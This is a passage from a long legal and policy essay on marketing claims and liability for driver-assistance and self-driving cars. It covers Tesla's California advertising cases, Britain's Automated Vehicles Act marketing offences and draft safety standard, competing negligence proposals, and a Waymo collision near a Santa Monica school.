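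Tesla relied on disclaimers here too. On the same webpage, it said that self-driving depended on "extensive software validation and regulatory approval". Judge Lin did not think this cancelled the claim, because a buyer could believe both that the hardware was ready and that officials still had to approve the software. The disclaimer may even have made matters worse by leading buyers to blame slow regulators for the delay, when there was evidence that Tesla had never applied to California for permission to deploy a car at Level 3 or above.

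Tesla said in its manuals and contracts that the driver must stay in charge, but this did not help the company either, because those documents described what the car could do at the time and LoSavio had paid for what it was supposed to do later.

### Whether every buyer saw the claim

A few thousand dollars is too little to justify an ordinary lawsuit against a large company, so buyers in this position usually need a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of many. To get damages this way, they must show that their common questions outweigh the individual ones. If a court had to ask each buyer what they had read before paying, a joint trial would have little point.

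Judge Lin found in August 2025 that the court could skip that step. Unlike most carmakers, Tesla sells directly to customers and does not advertise on television, and it explained what the packages did mainly on its Autopilot webpage. She thought it reasonable to infer that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on the package had read that page. She compared the claim to a product label, which courts assume buyers have seen.

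Tesla disputed this with website traffic data from December 2019, when over 11 million people visited the site but only about 14,000 visited the Autopilot page. Judge Lin replied, correctly, that most visitors to a carmaker's website are not buying this package. The relevant figure is the share of buyers who saw the page, which the traffic data don't show. If 5,000 people bought the package that month, the 14,000 visitors could have included all of them or hardly any.

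LoSavio also complained about Musk's prediction that a Tesla would soon drive itself from Los Angeles to New York. Judge Lin refused to certify a class over that prediction. Musk had made it only four times, it apparently never appeared on Tesla's website, and one of the tweets had drawn only about 300 likes, replies and other responses.

The classes she certified covered only Californians who had paid for the Full Self-Driving package between October 2016 and July 2024, and who had either bought it before Tesla introduced an arbitration agreement in May 2017 or opted out of that agreement. The classes excluded customers who had bought only the cheaper Enhanced Autopilot package, because Tesla did not sell that package as a route to full self-driving.

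On October 16, 2026, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel threw out the class certification. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla’s Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported that the panel found too many individual questions about what buyers had seen before they paid. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reported that there was no proof all of them had seen the same statement. The panel did not decide whether the statement was false.

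The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had urged this result in its *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Losavio v. Tesla Inc. Ninth Circuit* (2026), arguing that a court cannot certify a class in which substantial numbers of people never encountered the misleading statement. That seems fair, since someone who never saw a claim cannot have paid extra because of it, but it is unclear whether there were many such people in this case. I would guess most buyers had seen the page, but someone who ordered the package in a showroom after a test drive might easily have missed it. LoSavio's marketing expert had not yet surveyed any buyers, and a survey would have been better evidence than an inference from how Tesla sells its cars.

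Tesla's positions in the two cases on what its customers read seem inconsistent. It tells the Los Angeles court that every buyer saw its disclaimers, but it persuaded the Ninth Circuit that nobody could assume every buyer had seen its hardware claim. Both could be true if the disclaimers appeared at checkout and on the car's screen while the claim was on a page that buyers could skip. But Tesla put the disclaimer about regulatory approval on the same page as the hardware claim, so a buyer who skipped that page would have missed both.

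The drivers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard for certifying such cases, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. Full-court rehearings are rare, and the court does not appear to have answered yet. LoSavio's own claim survives whatever the court decides. Other buyers could go to small-claims court, where individuals in California can seek up to $12,500, but most of them probably won't.

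Buyers have not received anything from either case. The DMV did not have to show who had read a word to stop Tesla from using it, but its case ended with no refunds. The class action could have produced refunds, but only if the buyers could show which of them had read which statements.

### Puffery, predictions and facts

Puffery, or vague sales praise, played a small part in these rulings. Some customers had testified that they took the hardware claim as "mere puffery". Judge Lin gave this testimony little weight, because the test is how a reasonable buyer would understand the words, not how a few actual buyers did. The claim was also specific, since it concerned equipment that was either in the car or not, and Tesla repeated it for almost eight years to people deciding whether to pay extra.

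| Tesla's words | Who ruled on them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Full Self-Driving Capability" | DMV | False |
| "Autopilot" | DMV | Ambiguous but misleading |
| "No action required by the person in the driver's seat" | DMV | A claim about the present, and misleading |
| All new cars have the hardware for full self-driving | Judge Lin | Important to a reasonable buyer; truth undecided |
| Video of a Tesla driving itself, with the driver there "for legal reasons" | Judge Lin | Claim dismissed, because the car really was driving itself |
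| Driving with Tesla's technology is safer | Ninth Circuit, in a suit by investors | Not shown to be false |

Tesla mostly argued instead that its statements were about the future. It has missed many targets for self-driving, but a company that misses a target has not necessarily lied about it. This defence failed for the sentence about trips because that sentence was in the present tense. The hardware claim is also in the present tense, but it is harder to classify because nobody could fully test it until someone wrote software that drove the car without supervision. Tesla was in effect predicting what hardware future software would need, while telling buyers that the car already had that hardware.

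The video's legal significance differed between the two cases because LoSavio and the DMV had to prove different things. LoSavio needed a false statement, and the car in the video was driving itself, although badly. In the DMV's case, Tesla's suggestion that only "legal reasons" stood in its way counted against the company because it added to a misleading impression.

Investors fared worse than either. The Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld the dismissal of a suit alleging that Tesla and Musk had misled shareholders about the technology from 2019 to 2023. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025), the court wrote that Musk had not said the technology drove more safely than a human. Because Tesla had said that the system needed a "fully attentive driver", Musk was claiming only that a driver with the technology was safer than one without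 it. Tesla's warnings therefore helped it in this case, although they did not protect it from the DMV two weeks later. The results are compatible because a court expects investors to read a company's statements together, while a car buyer may notice little more than the technology's name.

### California's law on naming driver assistance

California also has a statute specifically against misleading marketing of Level 2 systems, Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 24011.5*. Senator Lena Gonzalez sponsored it after the DMV filed its first complaints against Tesla, according to IoT World Today's *California Bans Tesla From Calling Tech ‘Full Self Driving’* (2022). A maker or dealer may not name or market a Level 2 system in language that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car can function as an autonomous vehicle, or that the feature does something it does not. A violation counts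 as misleading advertising under section 11713, so the DMV can use its licensing powers to enforce the rule. Buyers must also receive a separate notice that names the feature and clearly describes its functions and limits.

The headline about a ban was premature, because the law took effect in January 2023 and Tesla was still using "Full Self-Driving Capability" when the DMV filed its November 2023 accusations. The DMV has not said it relied on the new law, and much of the advertising it challenged was older. There is no clear sign that anyone has enforced the naming rule on its own. The rule still makes the next case easier, because a regulator no longer has to argue that a product name can be an advertisement.

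It is less clear whether "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" complies. The DMV accepted the name, but "Full Self-Driving" still describes a car that drives itself, which "Supervised" contradicts.

### What changed on the road

Neither case required Tesla to change how its cars drive, including how they turn left, change lanes or exceed the speed limit. The DMV wanted Tesla to change its marketing language, which it could have done without changing the software. LoSavio wanted refunds and an order to stop Tesla from repeating the hardware claim until it was true.

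The new wording could improve safety if owners of a "supervised" system watch the road more closely. The new packages could also affect safety. KFI reported that Tesla had renamed Autopilot "Traffic Aware Cruise Control", but Autopilot also steered. If new cars come with only cruise control, buyers who want help with steering have to subscribe to FSD, which does far more of the driving. Some owners will then use less automation than they otherwise would have, and others much more. Nobody seems to have measured how this affects crashes.

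A company can comply in a false-advertising case by improving the car to match the claim or by changing the claim, and changing the claim is far cheaper. False-advertising law also doesn't cover accurate claims, such as Tesla's description of its Mad Max mode as faster than the others. However, the naming statute provides that complying with it does not alter "any existing duty of care", so if a car in Mad Max mode hits someone, Tesla can't defeat a negligence claim by pointing out that it named the feature properly.

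## Britain's reserved marketing words and its driving standard

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the British government may authorise a car to drive itself only if the car can do so safely and legally. From January 2027, only authorised cars may be advertised with certain words, including "self-driving". Tesla complied with California's order by changing its wording without changing its cars. A company can comply with British law the same way, but it then cannot advertise a car as "self-driving" until the car is authorised.

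### The self-driving test

Under section 1 of the Act, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its designers intended one of its features to let it "travel autonomously" and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. A Level 2 car can't pass, however well it drives, because a human has to watch it. The test applies to particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass for motorways and fail for city centres.

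A car travels "safely" if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. One illegal U-turn, like the one a Waymo made in San Bruno, would not by itself show that a car fails to travel legally. The Secretary of State for Transport decides what is acceptable, with particular regard to a statement of safety principles that so far exists only in draft.

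Most of this scheme is not yet running, but the government hopes to have all of it in place in the second half of 2027. Meanwhile, it has opened a pilot for self-driving taxis and buses, with the first passenger services due in late 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

### Two marketing offences

The marketing rules start earlier, on January 7, 2027. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) lists the eight reserved terms: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". Grammatical variants such as "drives itself" are also reserved. Parliament had until October 17 to block the regulations and did not, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* (2026).

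Osborne Clarke's *Advertising and Marketing* (2026) explains that the restriction on "automated" and "autonomous" covers only descriptions of the whole vehicle or its overall driving capability. A maker can therefore still advertise "autonomous emergency braking".

Using a reserved term for an unauthorised vehicle is an offence under section 78 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Section 79 covers confusing messages that don't use the reserved terms.

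| | Section 78: reserved terms | Section 79: confusion |
|---|---|---|
| What the business promotes or supplies | A road vehicle, or equipment for one, including software | Any product or service |
| What makes the message illegal | It contains a reserved term, or something easily mistaken for one, and the vehicle is not authorised | It is likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally |
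| Defence about meaning | Nobody could reasonably have thought the term concerned automation, as in "self-drive van hire" | None |
| Defence of taking care | The business aimed the term only at people outside Great Britain and took all reasonable precautions to keep it from misleading people there | The business took all reasonable precautions to prevent confusion |
| Defence for publishers and other outsiders | They did not supply the vehicle or write the message, and had no reason to suspect an offence | The same, for the product or service |

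Both offences apply only to businesses, and only to messages directed at "end-users", meaning roughly people who drive or might drive the vehicle. A business can commit either offence anywhere in the world, but it must have reason to expect that the message will reach end-users in Great Britain. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. A director who consents to the offence, or whose neglect leads to it, is also guilty.

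Under section 79, a court must assume that an unauthorised vehicle cannot drive itself, so a company can't defend an advertisement by proving that its car can. Without this rule, which seems harsh, a company could skip authorisation and argue about its software in front of a jury. In the American cases, by contrast, Tesla's opponents had to show that its claims were false or misleading.

The offences do not cover an owner who posts a video of a car "driving itself", because the owner is not acting in the course of business. According to CCAV, the government's centre for automated vehicles, they also do not cover statements to investors, although buyers may well hear what a famous chief executive tells shareholders.

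The Department for Transport will normally have to go to court to punish anyone, though it can accept a promise to stop. The Competition and Markets Authority can act faster under a separate consumer law. Morgan Lewis notes that the authority can order refunds or other redress without going to court, and can fine a business up to 10% of its global turnover or £300,000, whichever is greater.

### Three advertisements

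Suppose the makers of Glide, the imaginary Level 2 system with the slogan "it sees the gap and goes", bring it to Britain in 2027.

They first try a website with the words "Glide, the self-driving family car. Driver must supervise at all times", which is an offence under section 78. CCAV considered almost the same example in 2025 and concluded that a caveat makes no difference. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", the name that California's DMV accepted, would apparently be illegal in British marketing for the same reason. Tesla's new European name, Tesla Assisted Driving, avoids the problem. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) discusses the change as a possible step towards approval in Britain as well.

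The makers then produce a television advert in which a man at the wheel reads a story to a child in the back while a voiceover says, "Glide takes you from your door to theirs." The advert uses no reserved term, but it would probably confuse drivers about whether they have to watch the road, which is an offence under section 79. A line of small print would hardly count as taking all reasonable precautions. The case against the slogan without the film would be much weaker, because any car can take you from door to door. The slogan "It sees the gap and goes" would probably be legal, since it describes how the car drives and not whether someone must supervise it.

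The last advertisement reads, "Buy a Glide today. Next year, it's your own robotaxi." "Robotaxi" is not a reserved term, and the government does not appear to have said how it would treat the word. Buyers are end-users, so the advertisement could still breach section 79. The makers could argue that "next year" tells buyers the car can't drive itself now. CCAV rejected a similar argument about reserved terms, warning that viewers "do not necessarily absorb the precise meaning of every statement". It thought that even a true television claim such as "we have applied for authorisation to allow it to drive itself" would break section 78. For "robotaxi", though, a prosecutor would have to prove that confusion was likely, and the outcome could depend on the rest of the advertisement.

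These two offences would not stop a company that only sells rides from using "robotaxi", even for an unauthorised prototype with a safety driver, because its passengers do not control the vehicle and so are not end-users. An older law might, because using the word "taxi" to advertise a vehicle that has no taxi licence is an offence in some circumstances.

"Autopilot" is not on the list either. CCAV thought a company might be able to use such a name without misleading anyone, and preferred to judge the overall effect of the marketing under section 79. This approach is sensible because surveys have found confusion even about unfamiliar names, but it leaves companies less sure of what they may say. The industry group techUK saw a risk in the confusion offence unless the government defined it more tightly.

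### Germany and China

In July 2020, a Munich regional court ruled that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot", along with related claims about autonomous driving, broke Germany's general rules against misleading advertising. The ruling was open to appeal, so it may not be the final position in German law. The German officials who later objected to the name Full Self-Driving had no problem with the technology itself, according to TechRadar's *Germany could force Tesla to ditch its misleading ‘Full Self Driving’ name*.

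China moved faster than Britain and restricted more words. In February 2025, its industry ministry prohibited companies from naming or marketing driver assistance in ways that suggested the car could drive itself. On March 29, a Xiaomi SU7 using its Navigation on Autopilot mode crashed, killing three students. On April 16, the ministry issued further guidance against advertising driver assistance as "autonomous driving", "smart driving" or "intelligent driving", according to CCAV. Xiaomi renamed its Pilot Pro system Assisted Driving Pro.

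Britain has not reserved "smart" or "intelligent", so a British prosecutor would have to show that such a word was likely to confuse drivers. Chinese officials can object to the word itself.

### As safe as whom?

A company that wants to use the reserved words needs a car that drives well enough, so a lot depends on the standard. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, spent four years on automated vehicles and put forward three options:

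- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

The last option is the easiest to meet, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. The middle option is the hardest if read literally, because it allows no crash that is the car's fault. Everyone who responded agreed that automated cars should be safer than human drivers, but they disagreed about how much safer, and the Law Commissions left the decision to ministers.

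The Act requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. In the draft principles of June 2026, CCAV proposed equivalence to careful and competent drivers as the minimum, although the Act allows a higher standard.

The government argued that matching careful and competent drivers would already be an improvement on average driving. It found no agreed definition of a higher standard, and most of the behaviours people suggested for one were also suggested for careful and competent driving. It also argued that a new United Nations regulation uses the same benchmark, so a stricter British rule would give developers more to prove and delay cars that might save lives. One respondent warned that overcautious automated cars might provoke human drivers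 into driving aggressively.

The argument about delay depends on how long the delay is. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes a year over a certain mileage, cars meeting the proposed standard would have 60, and better cars, available a year later, would have 40. The proposed standard prevents 40 crashes a year from the start, and the stricter one prevents 60 a year from the second year on. After three years, both have prevented 120, and from then on the stricter standard is ahead. But if the first cars would have improved anyway through software updates, the stricter standard might never catch up.

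The government cited older figures from Waymo's American record as evidence that automated cars can already beat average drivers. The figures also weaken the case against a higher standard, because they suggest that at least one company could meet it. The government conceded that the results might not apply to other companies or to Britain. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was also unconvinced that results from American cities would carry over to London's more complex roads.

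### Why there is no number

Some people wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government replied that proving a car had met one would take a huge amount of driving, and that the results would not be available when ministers had to decide whether to authorise the car. Collision rates also vary by type of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions, which makes local comparisons unreliable.

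A rough calculation supports the government. In a 2025 response to CCAV, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) cited estimates that a human driver has a serious or fatal collision about once every one to two million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have fewer than one such collision per two million miles, a company would need to drive them about six million miles without one. A pilot fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take about 20 months to cover that distance. To show that the cars had half the human rate, the fleet would need about 40 months without such a collision.

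This is a good reason not to require a numerical target before authorisation, but a weaker reason not to set one afterwards. The Secretary of State must report every year on how the authorised fleet is performing, and a large fleet would eventually produce enough data to test against a target.

### Testing behaviour instead

The draft contains ten principles for how a self-driving vehicle should behave. Principle 1 is that it should follow traffic laws, including speed limits, and the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules. Under principle 5, it should drive predictably, in a way that other road users understand, and signal clearly. Principle 7 requires it to interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision, and to be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, children and others. Another principle is that it should not disproportionately increase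 the risk to any group, so fewer crashes between cars would not excuse more injuries to cyclists.

These principles give mixed results when applied to Waymo's more assertive habits. Passing a stopped delivery lorry would probably be fine, because Britain's rules on solid centre lines, unlike California's, expressly allow a driver to cross one to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. Going around the lorry, as a human driver would, might also make the car more predictable than waiting behind it.

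A self-driving car that moves off as soon as a pedestrian clears its bumper would do badly under these principles. Under the Highway Code, drivers should give pedestrians plenty of time to cross and should not harass them by edging forward. Ignoring this advice is not in itself a criminal offence, but principle 1 covers the Code as well as the law. Moving off this early also frightens the people principle 7 is meant to protect. Many human drivers do it, but that is a poor defence because the benchmark is a careful driver.

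The principles are least helpful for turns across oncoming traffic (right turns in Britain). Under the Highway Code, drivers should wait for a safe gap, but it doesn't specify how many seconds that is. An engineer can't determine from the ten principles whether to choose six seconds or eight, so an assessor would have to judge whether the car looked careful.

That judgement could count against timid driving as well as bold driving. Britain's driving-test agency and its vehicle-approval authority have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, initially to assess commercial pilot schemes. Human learners can fail their test for undue hesitation. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard that automated vehicles were causing risk through both hesitancy and unexpected manoeuvres, so British assessors have reason to look for both.

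A self-driving car with Tesla's 10% speed margin would contradict principle 1, even if everyone around it was speeding. Companies that train software to imitate people also have to select their data, because under principle 10 any data from human drivers should sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and obey traffic rules. But these principles apply only to cars that drive themselves. Tesla's supervised system would go through ordinary vehicle approval, so Britain could in theory let a supervised car speed but forbid an unsupervised one from doing so.

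### Too low or too vague

RoSPA had told CCAV in 2025 that careful human driving should be "a floor, not a ceiling". It pointed out that even careful people have lapses, while a machine with good sensors can monitor its surroundings all the time. CIHT (2026), the professional body for highway engineers, made a similar objection to the draft. It wants automated vehicles to measurably reduce deaths and serious injuries, and wants the principles to explicitly put pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists first.

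The government could answer that the draft calls equivalence the minimum. But a company that has reached the minimum has less reason to go further, and it might use its technical advantage to save time instead. With hard braking on a dry road, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 33 metres to stop from 30 mph. A car that reacts in half a second can stop in the same distance from about 41 mph. Speed limits rule out the extra speed in a 30 mph zone, but a company could save time by having its cars accept smaller gaps, and then argue that they were still as safe as careful drivers. This is the best argument for a higher standard, because it concerns how companies would respond to the lower one. It is also a good argument for testing behaviour, since an assessor can object to a small gap before anyone has crashed.

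The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Participants in the government's workshops found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, but liked it more once they learned it meant better than average. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport-technology industry, supports the draft but calls for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. Cycling UK's *Self-driving vehicles* (2022) expressed fears about the phrase "careful and competent".

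British courts already compare drivers with a competent and careful one when they decide whether driving was careless or dangerous. But they make that comparison after the event, so it is little help to an engineer choosing a setting in advance. The Dutch vehicle authority has been considering a more concrete definition for automated lane-keeping, which would compare the software with a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

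Even if good behaviour were described precisely, it would be hard to test whether a car meets the description. The government assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will, as a group, be as safe as careful drivers. An examiner can infer a lot about a person from a short drive, because someone who stops properly for one school bus will probably stop for the next. But Waymo's cars sometimes stopped correctly for a school bus and then drove past it. Assessors would need simulations and a long record of real driving to find failures like that, and the draft allows for both.

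The consultation closed on September 9, 2026, and the government does not appear to have published its response. The draft dates from Keir Starmer's government, and Andy Burnham's government, which took office in July, could still change it. The marketing rules will come into force in January either way, so for some months Britain may have no car on sale that companies can legally advertise as self-driving.

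## Judging the software as a driver: the negligence proposal and its rivals

British officials will compare an automated car with a careful human driver before authorising the car to drive itself. Law professor William Widen and engineer Philip Koopman want American courts to make a similar comparison after a crash, to decide whether the manufacturer must pay. Under their proposal, an injured person could sue over what the car did, as if a human had been driving, without having to find the fault in its software.

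### A driver that can be negligent

A pedestrian hit by a driverless car has no human driver to sue. The pedestrian can sue the manufacturer over a defective product or careless design, but the complaint may simply be that the car ran a red light. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) proposed that legislatures close this gap with a legal fiction that treats the driving system as a "computer driver" capable of negligence. The manufacturer would pay for the harm caused by the system's negligent driving.

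*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) contains a model statute under which a computer driver would be negligent if a court or jury found that it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would have in similar circumstances. The manufacturer could still argue that the victim was partly at fault, as a human driver could. Koopman (2023) stressed in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* that the benchmark is a reasonable driver, not an average one.

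Suppose a carmaker advertises, "Take a nap and leave the driving to us!" While a customer naps, the car runs a red light and kills someone in a crosswalk, and the police arrest the customer. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, use this example to show how unsettled the law is. They argue that the manufacturer should be responsible, because a human who ran that light would almost certainly have been negligent.

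Some lawyers object that software cannot be careless. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on programming traffic rules into cars, words such as "carelessness" and "inattention" describe states that only human minds can have. But courts judge negligence mostly by conduct. In the 1856 English definition that the same paper quotes, negligence includes doing something that "a prudent and reasonable man would not do". A driver who makes a turn sincerely believing the gap is big enough can still be negligent, so a jury could judge the same turn by software without asking what the software believed.

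### Who was driving at the time

A car that shares the driving with a human is harder to judge. Widen and Koopman propose sorting every moment of driving into one of four modes. In conventional mode the human drives and owes the duty of care, while in autonomous mode the computer driver owes it. In testing mode the person on board usually works for the developer, which is already liable for its employees' negligence at work.

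The fourth mode, supervisory, covers Level 2 systems such as Tesla's. Koopman describes two rules for it: the car must monitor its driver effectively, and the driver must intervene when a reasonable person would know to do so. Koopman wants to keep the driver from becoming a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

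Both rules would have mattered in the Key Largo case. The facts count against both George McGee, who was not watching the road, and Tesla, whose car kept letting him switch Autopilot back on after he had repeatedly ignored its warnings. The Miami jury divided the blame similarly through product liability. Before that verdict, Robertson (2024) argued in *Litigating Partial Autonomy* that existing law already allowed shared responsibility, partly because carmakers had worked so hard to win drivers' trust.

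When a computer driver hands control back to a human, the model statute sets a period during which the human cannot be at fault as a matter of law. Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 40 mph and returns control two seconds before it would reach a stationary lorry. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard still hits the lorry at about 31 mph. Without the rule, the company could point out that a human was in control at the moment of impact. A few American states deny compensation to anyone who was even slightly at fault, so an injured driver there could receive nothing for having reacted half a second late.

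Setting the length of the protected period is the difficult part. In the AAA Foundation's road experiment, some drivers took five seconds or longer to respond when the system returned control, even though they were meant to be supervising it. Someone absorbed in a film would presumably need longer. But a very long period would excuse a driver who looked up, saw a lorry ahead and did nothing.

Koopman told Congress in 2023 that one carmaker was promising customers they could play video games on the dashboard, but would not commit to taking responsibility for a crash that happened while they played. Under the four modes, the company could not make that promise and also avoid responsibility, because the computer is driving if the system lets the human stop watching.

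### Why negligence instead of a defect

Product liability already allows an injured person to sue the manufacturer, so it isn't obvious that anyone needs a computer driver. Koopman told Congress that product liability should be "a last resort", and the main reason is cost. If a human driver runs a red light and breaks someone's wrist, the insurer can usually settle from the police report. To prove a design defect in driving software, the victim may need experts to examine the code, the training data and the alternatives. If the wrist is worth $40,000 and the experts charge $200,000, no sensible lawyer will take the case. (Both figures are made up, but the problem is real.)

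The proposal would also preserve the American division of labour, in which the federal government regulates vehicles and states regulate drivers. If the law treats driving software only as equipment, states could lose much of their say over how cars behave on their roads.

*Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2020) disputes the growing consensus that robots pose formidable challenges to negligence and design-defect law. The title plays on *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", the doctrine that lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that does not normally happen without it. Product-liability law has a similar rule for obvious malfunctions. Someone hit by a self-driving car that ran a red light might therefore get their case to a jury without examining the car's code.

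That works for red lights, but it helps less with a choice such as accepting a six-second gap in traffic instead of waiting for an eight-second one. In that case the car has not malfunctioned, because it did what its designers intended. The victim would have to challenge the design or persuade a jury that a careful driver would have waited, an argument the computer-driver rule would allow.

Koopman and Widen discuss such a turn, based on a real robotaxi crash. The car began to turn across a multi-lane road at night because it calculated that a speeding oncoming driver would have to slow down and turn off. The other driver went straight instead, and the robotaxi made an emergency stop in that driver's lane, where they collided. The speeding driver deserved much of the blame, but an attentive human would probably have waited for the oncoming car to pass.

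### Abbott's test for safer machines

Widen and Koopman want courts to apply negligence to driving software so that victims can sue more easily. In *The Reasonable Computer*, Ryan Abbott (2018) also argues for negligence, but he wants to relieve manufacturers of strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, so that safer machines replace people sooner.

Abbott worries that strict liability could make the safer driver pay more. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 60 of them through negligence, and automated cars would have 70 over the same distance. If the manufacturer must pay for every crash, it pays for 70, while the humans pay for only their 60 negligent ones. In practice the difference is smaller, because strict liability still requires a crash victim to prove a defect.

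Under Abbott's proposal, a manufacturer must first prove that its system is more likely than not safer on average than a person. If it succeeds, the court judges the car's act under the more lenient negligence standard, as it would a human's. If it fails, strict liability applies. For example, a company might predict one death per 200 million miles, but it would lose the negligence standard if the victim's lawyers showed that the real figure was one per 50 million.

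The average covers all of the system's driving. Abbott imagines self-driving cars that are better than people at avoiding collisions in general but worse at avoiding white cars. Because the cars are safer on average, negligence would still be the legal test for a collision with a white car, but the company would probably lose because a reasonable driver would have seen the car.

In Abbott's later stages, once automated driving is safer than human driving and practical to use, courts would judge human drivers by what a computer would have done, so a person's best efforts might not meet the standard. Eventually, courts would judge computers by the standard of other computers. Widen and Koopman keep the human as the benchmark, so their rule would not require a company to make its cars drive better than an attentive human, even if it could easily do so.

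### Testing before sale

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues that because every car in a fleet runs the same software, a crash by a fully functioning automated car should be treated as a question about the design of the whole system. Geistfeld considers performance in testing before sale the best evidence about that design. Under this approach, a manufacturer would have met its duty if it tested the system adequately, found it reasonably safe and warned buyers of the remaining risk. It would still be liable for a crash caused by, say, a broken sensor.

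There are good arguments for a testing standard that engineers know in advance. A jury that faults a car for one left turn is in effect asking the company to change how its cars make every left turn, though it has heard evidence about only one. Another jury may hear a case in which the car waited too long and was hit from behind. Engineers cannot satisfy both juries, but they can meet a known standard.

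The approach fits software that changes slowly. But Waymo's trouble with school buses came partly from a new software version it released in August 2025, years after it began carrying passengers. The company would have to repeat much of the testing for each important update, and a court would have to decide which updates were important.

### Fleet-wide crash rates

Companies often respond to criticism of a crash by citing their overall safety record. As a legal rule, this defense would clear a manufacturer of liability for a driving error if its fleet had fewer crashes than human drivers would over the same miles.

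There is a case for judging the software by its overall crash record. A human driver's record is weak evidence of how careful the driver is, because most people drive for years without a serious crash. Waymo's software has driven 270 million miles, which makes its record much more informative. A company that changes its software in response to one terrible crash may also cause more crashes of another kind, which only the totals would reveal.

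But the totals can mislead. Koopman and Widen note that the fatality rate in Pennsylvania differs by a factor of about five between the safest and most dangerous types of road, so a fleet that keeps to safe roads could easily beat the average. They also imagine automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than the average car, entirely because they all have automatic emergency braking. The same cars would be even safer with human drivers, so the driving software makes them less safe even though their total is better than average.

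A fleet can also reduce total deaths while distributing the harm unfairly. Koopman and Widen imagine one that halves road deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses. They add that saving a thousand lives does not entitle a person to commit one homicide.

Victims would also struggle to get mileage data. Waymo publishes its mileage, but other operators of highly automated cars release little or nothing, and no national rule requires them to, as IIHS points out. Under a fleet-wide test, such a company could win simply because the victim lacked the mileage needed to calculate its crash rate.

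| Approach | What the injured person must prove |
|---|---|
| Widen and Koopman | The car drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would have, and this caused the harm |
| Abbott | The same, if the company has proved its system safer on average than a person; otherwise a defect that caused the harm |
| Geistfeld | The manufacturer tested or warned inadequately, the design was not reasonably safe, or this car malfunctioned, and this caused the harm |
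| Fleet-wide crash rates | The whole fleet crashes more often than comparable human drivers, and the car caused the harm |

### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, emerging from behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. These facts come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

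The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. If the car had been traveling at a steady 17 mph, it would have been slightly over the limit in that zone. It may instead have accelerated gently from 15 mph at the boundary. The NTSB has not said which happened.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A car has less than a fifth as much kinetic energy at 6 mph as at 14. The NTSB has not published its own estimate of the impact speed.

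Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of what other drivers would have done. If every car brakes at 7 metres per second squared and the modelled human starts braking one second after the girl appears, the figures imply that she came into view about nine metres ahead and that the Waymo started braking 0.3 seconds sooner than the human would have.

| Driver | Speed before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
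| Attentive human at the speed limit | 25 mph | Hits her at 25 mph, before braking |
| Attentive human in Waymo's model | 17 mph | Hits her at about 14 mph |
| Waymo | 17 mph | Hits her at just under 6 mph |
| Attentive human, slightly slower | 15 mph | Hits her at about 8 mph |
| Waymo, slightly slower | 15 mph | Stops about a metre short |
| Attentive human who had slowed for the school | 13 mph | Stops less than a metre short |

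The same cars stop in time for any human reaction time from 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. The calculation assumes the girl would have been in the same place, although she would have moved further by the time a slower car arrived.

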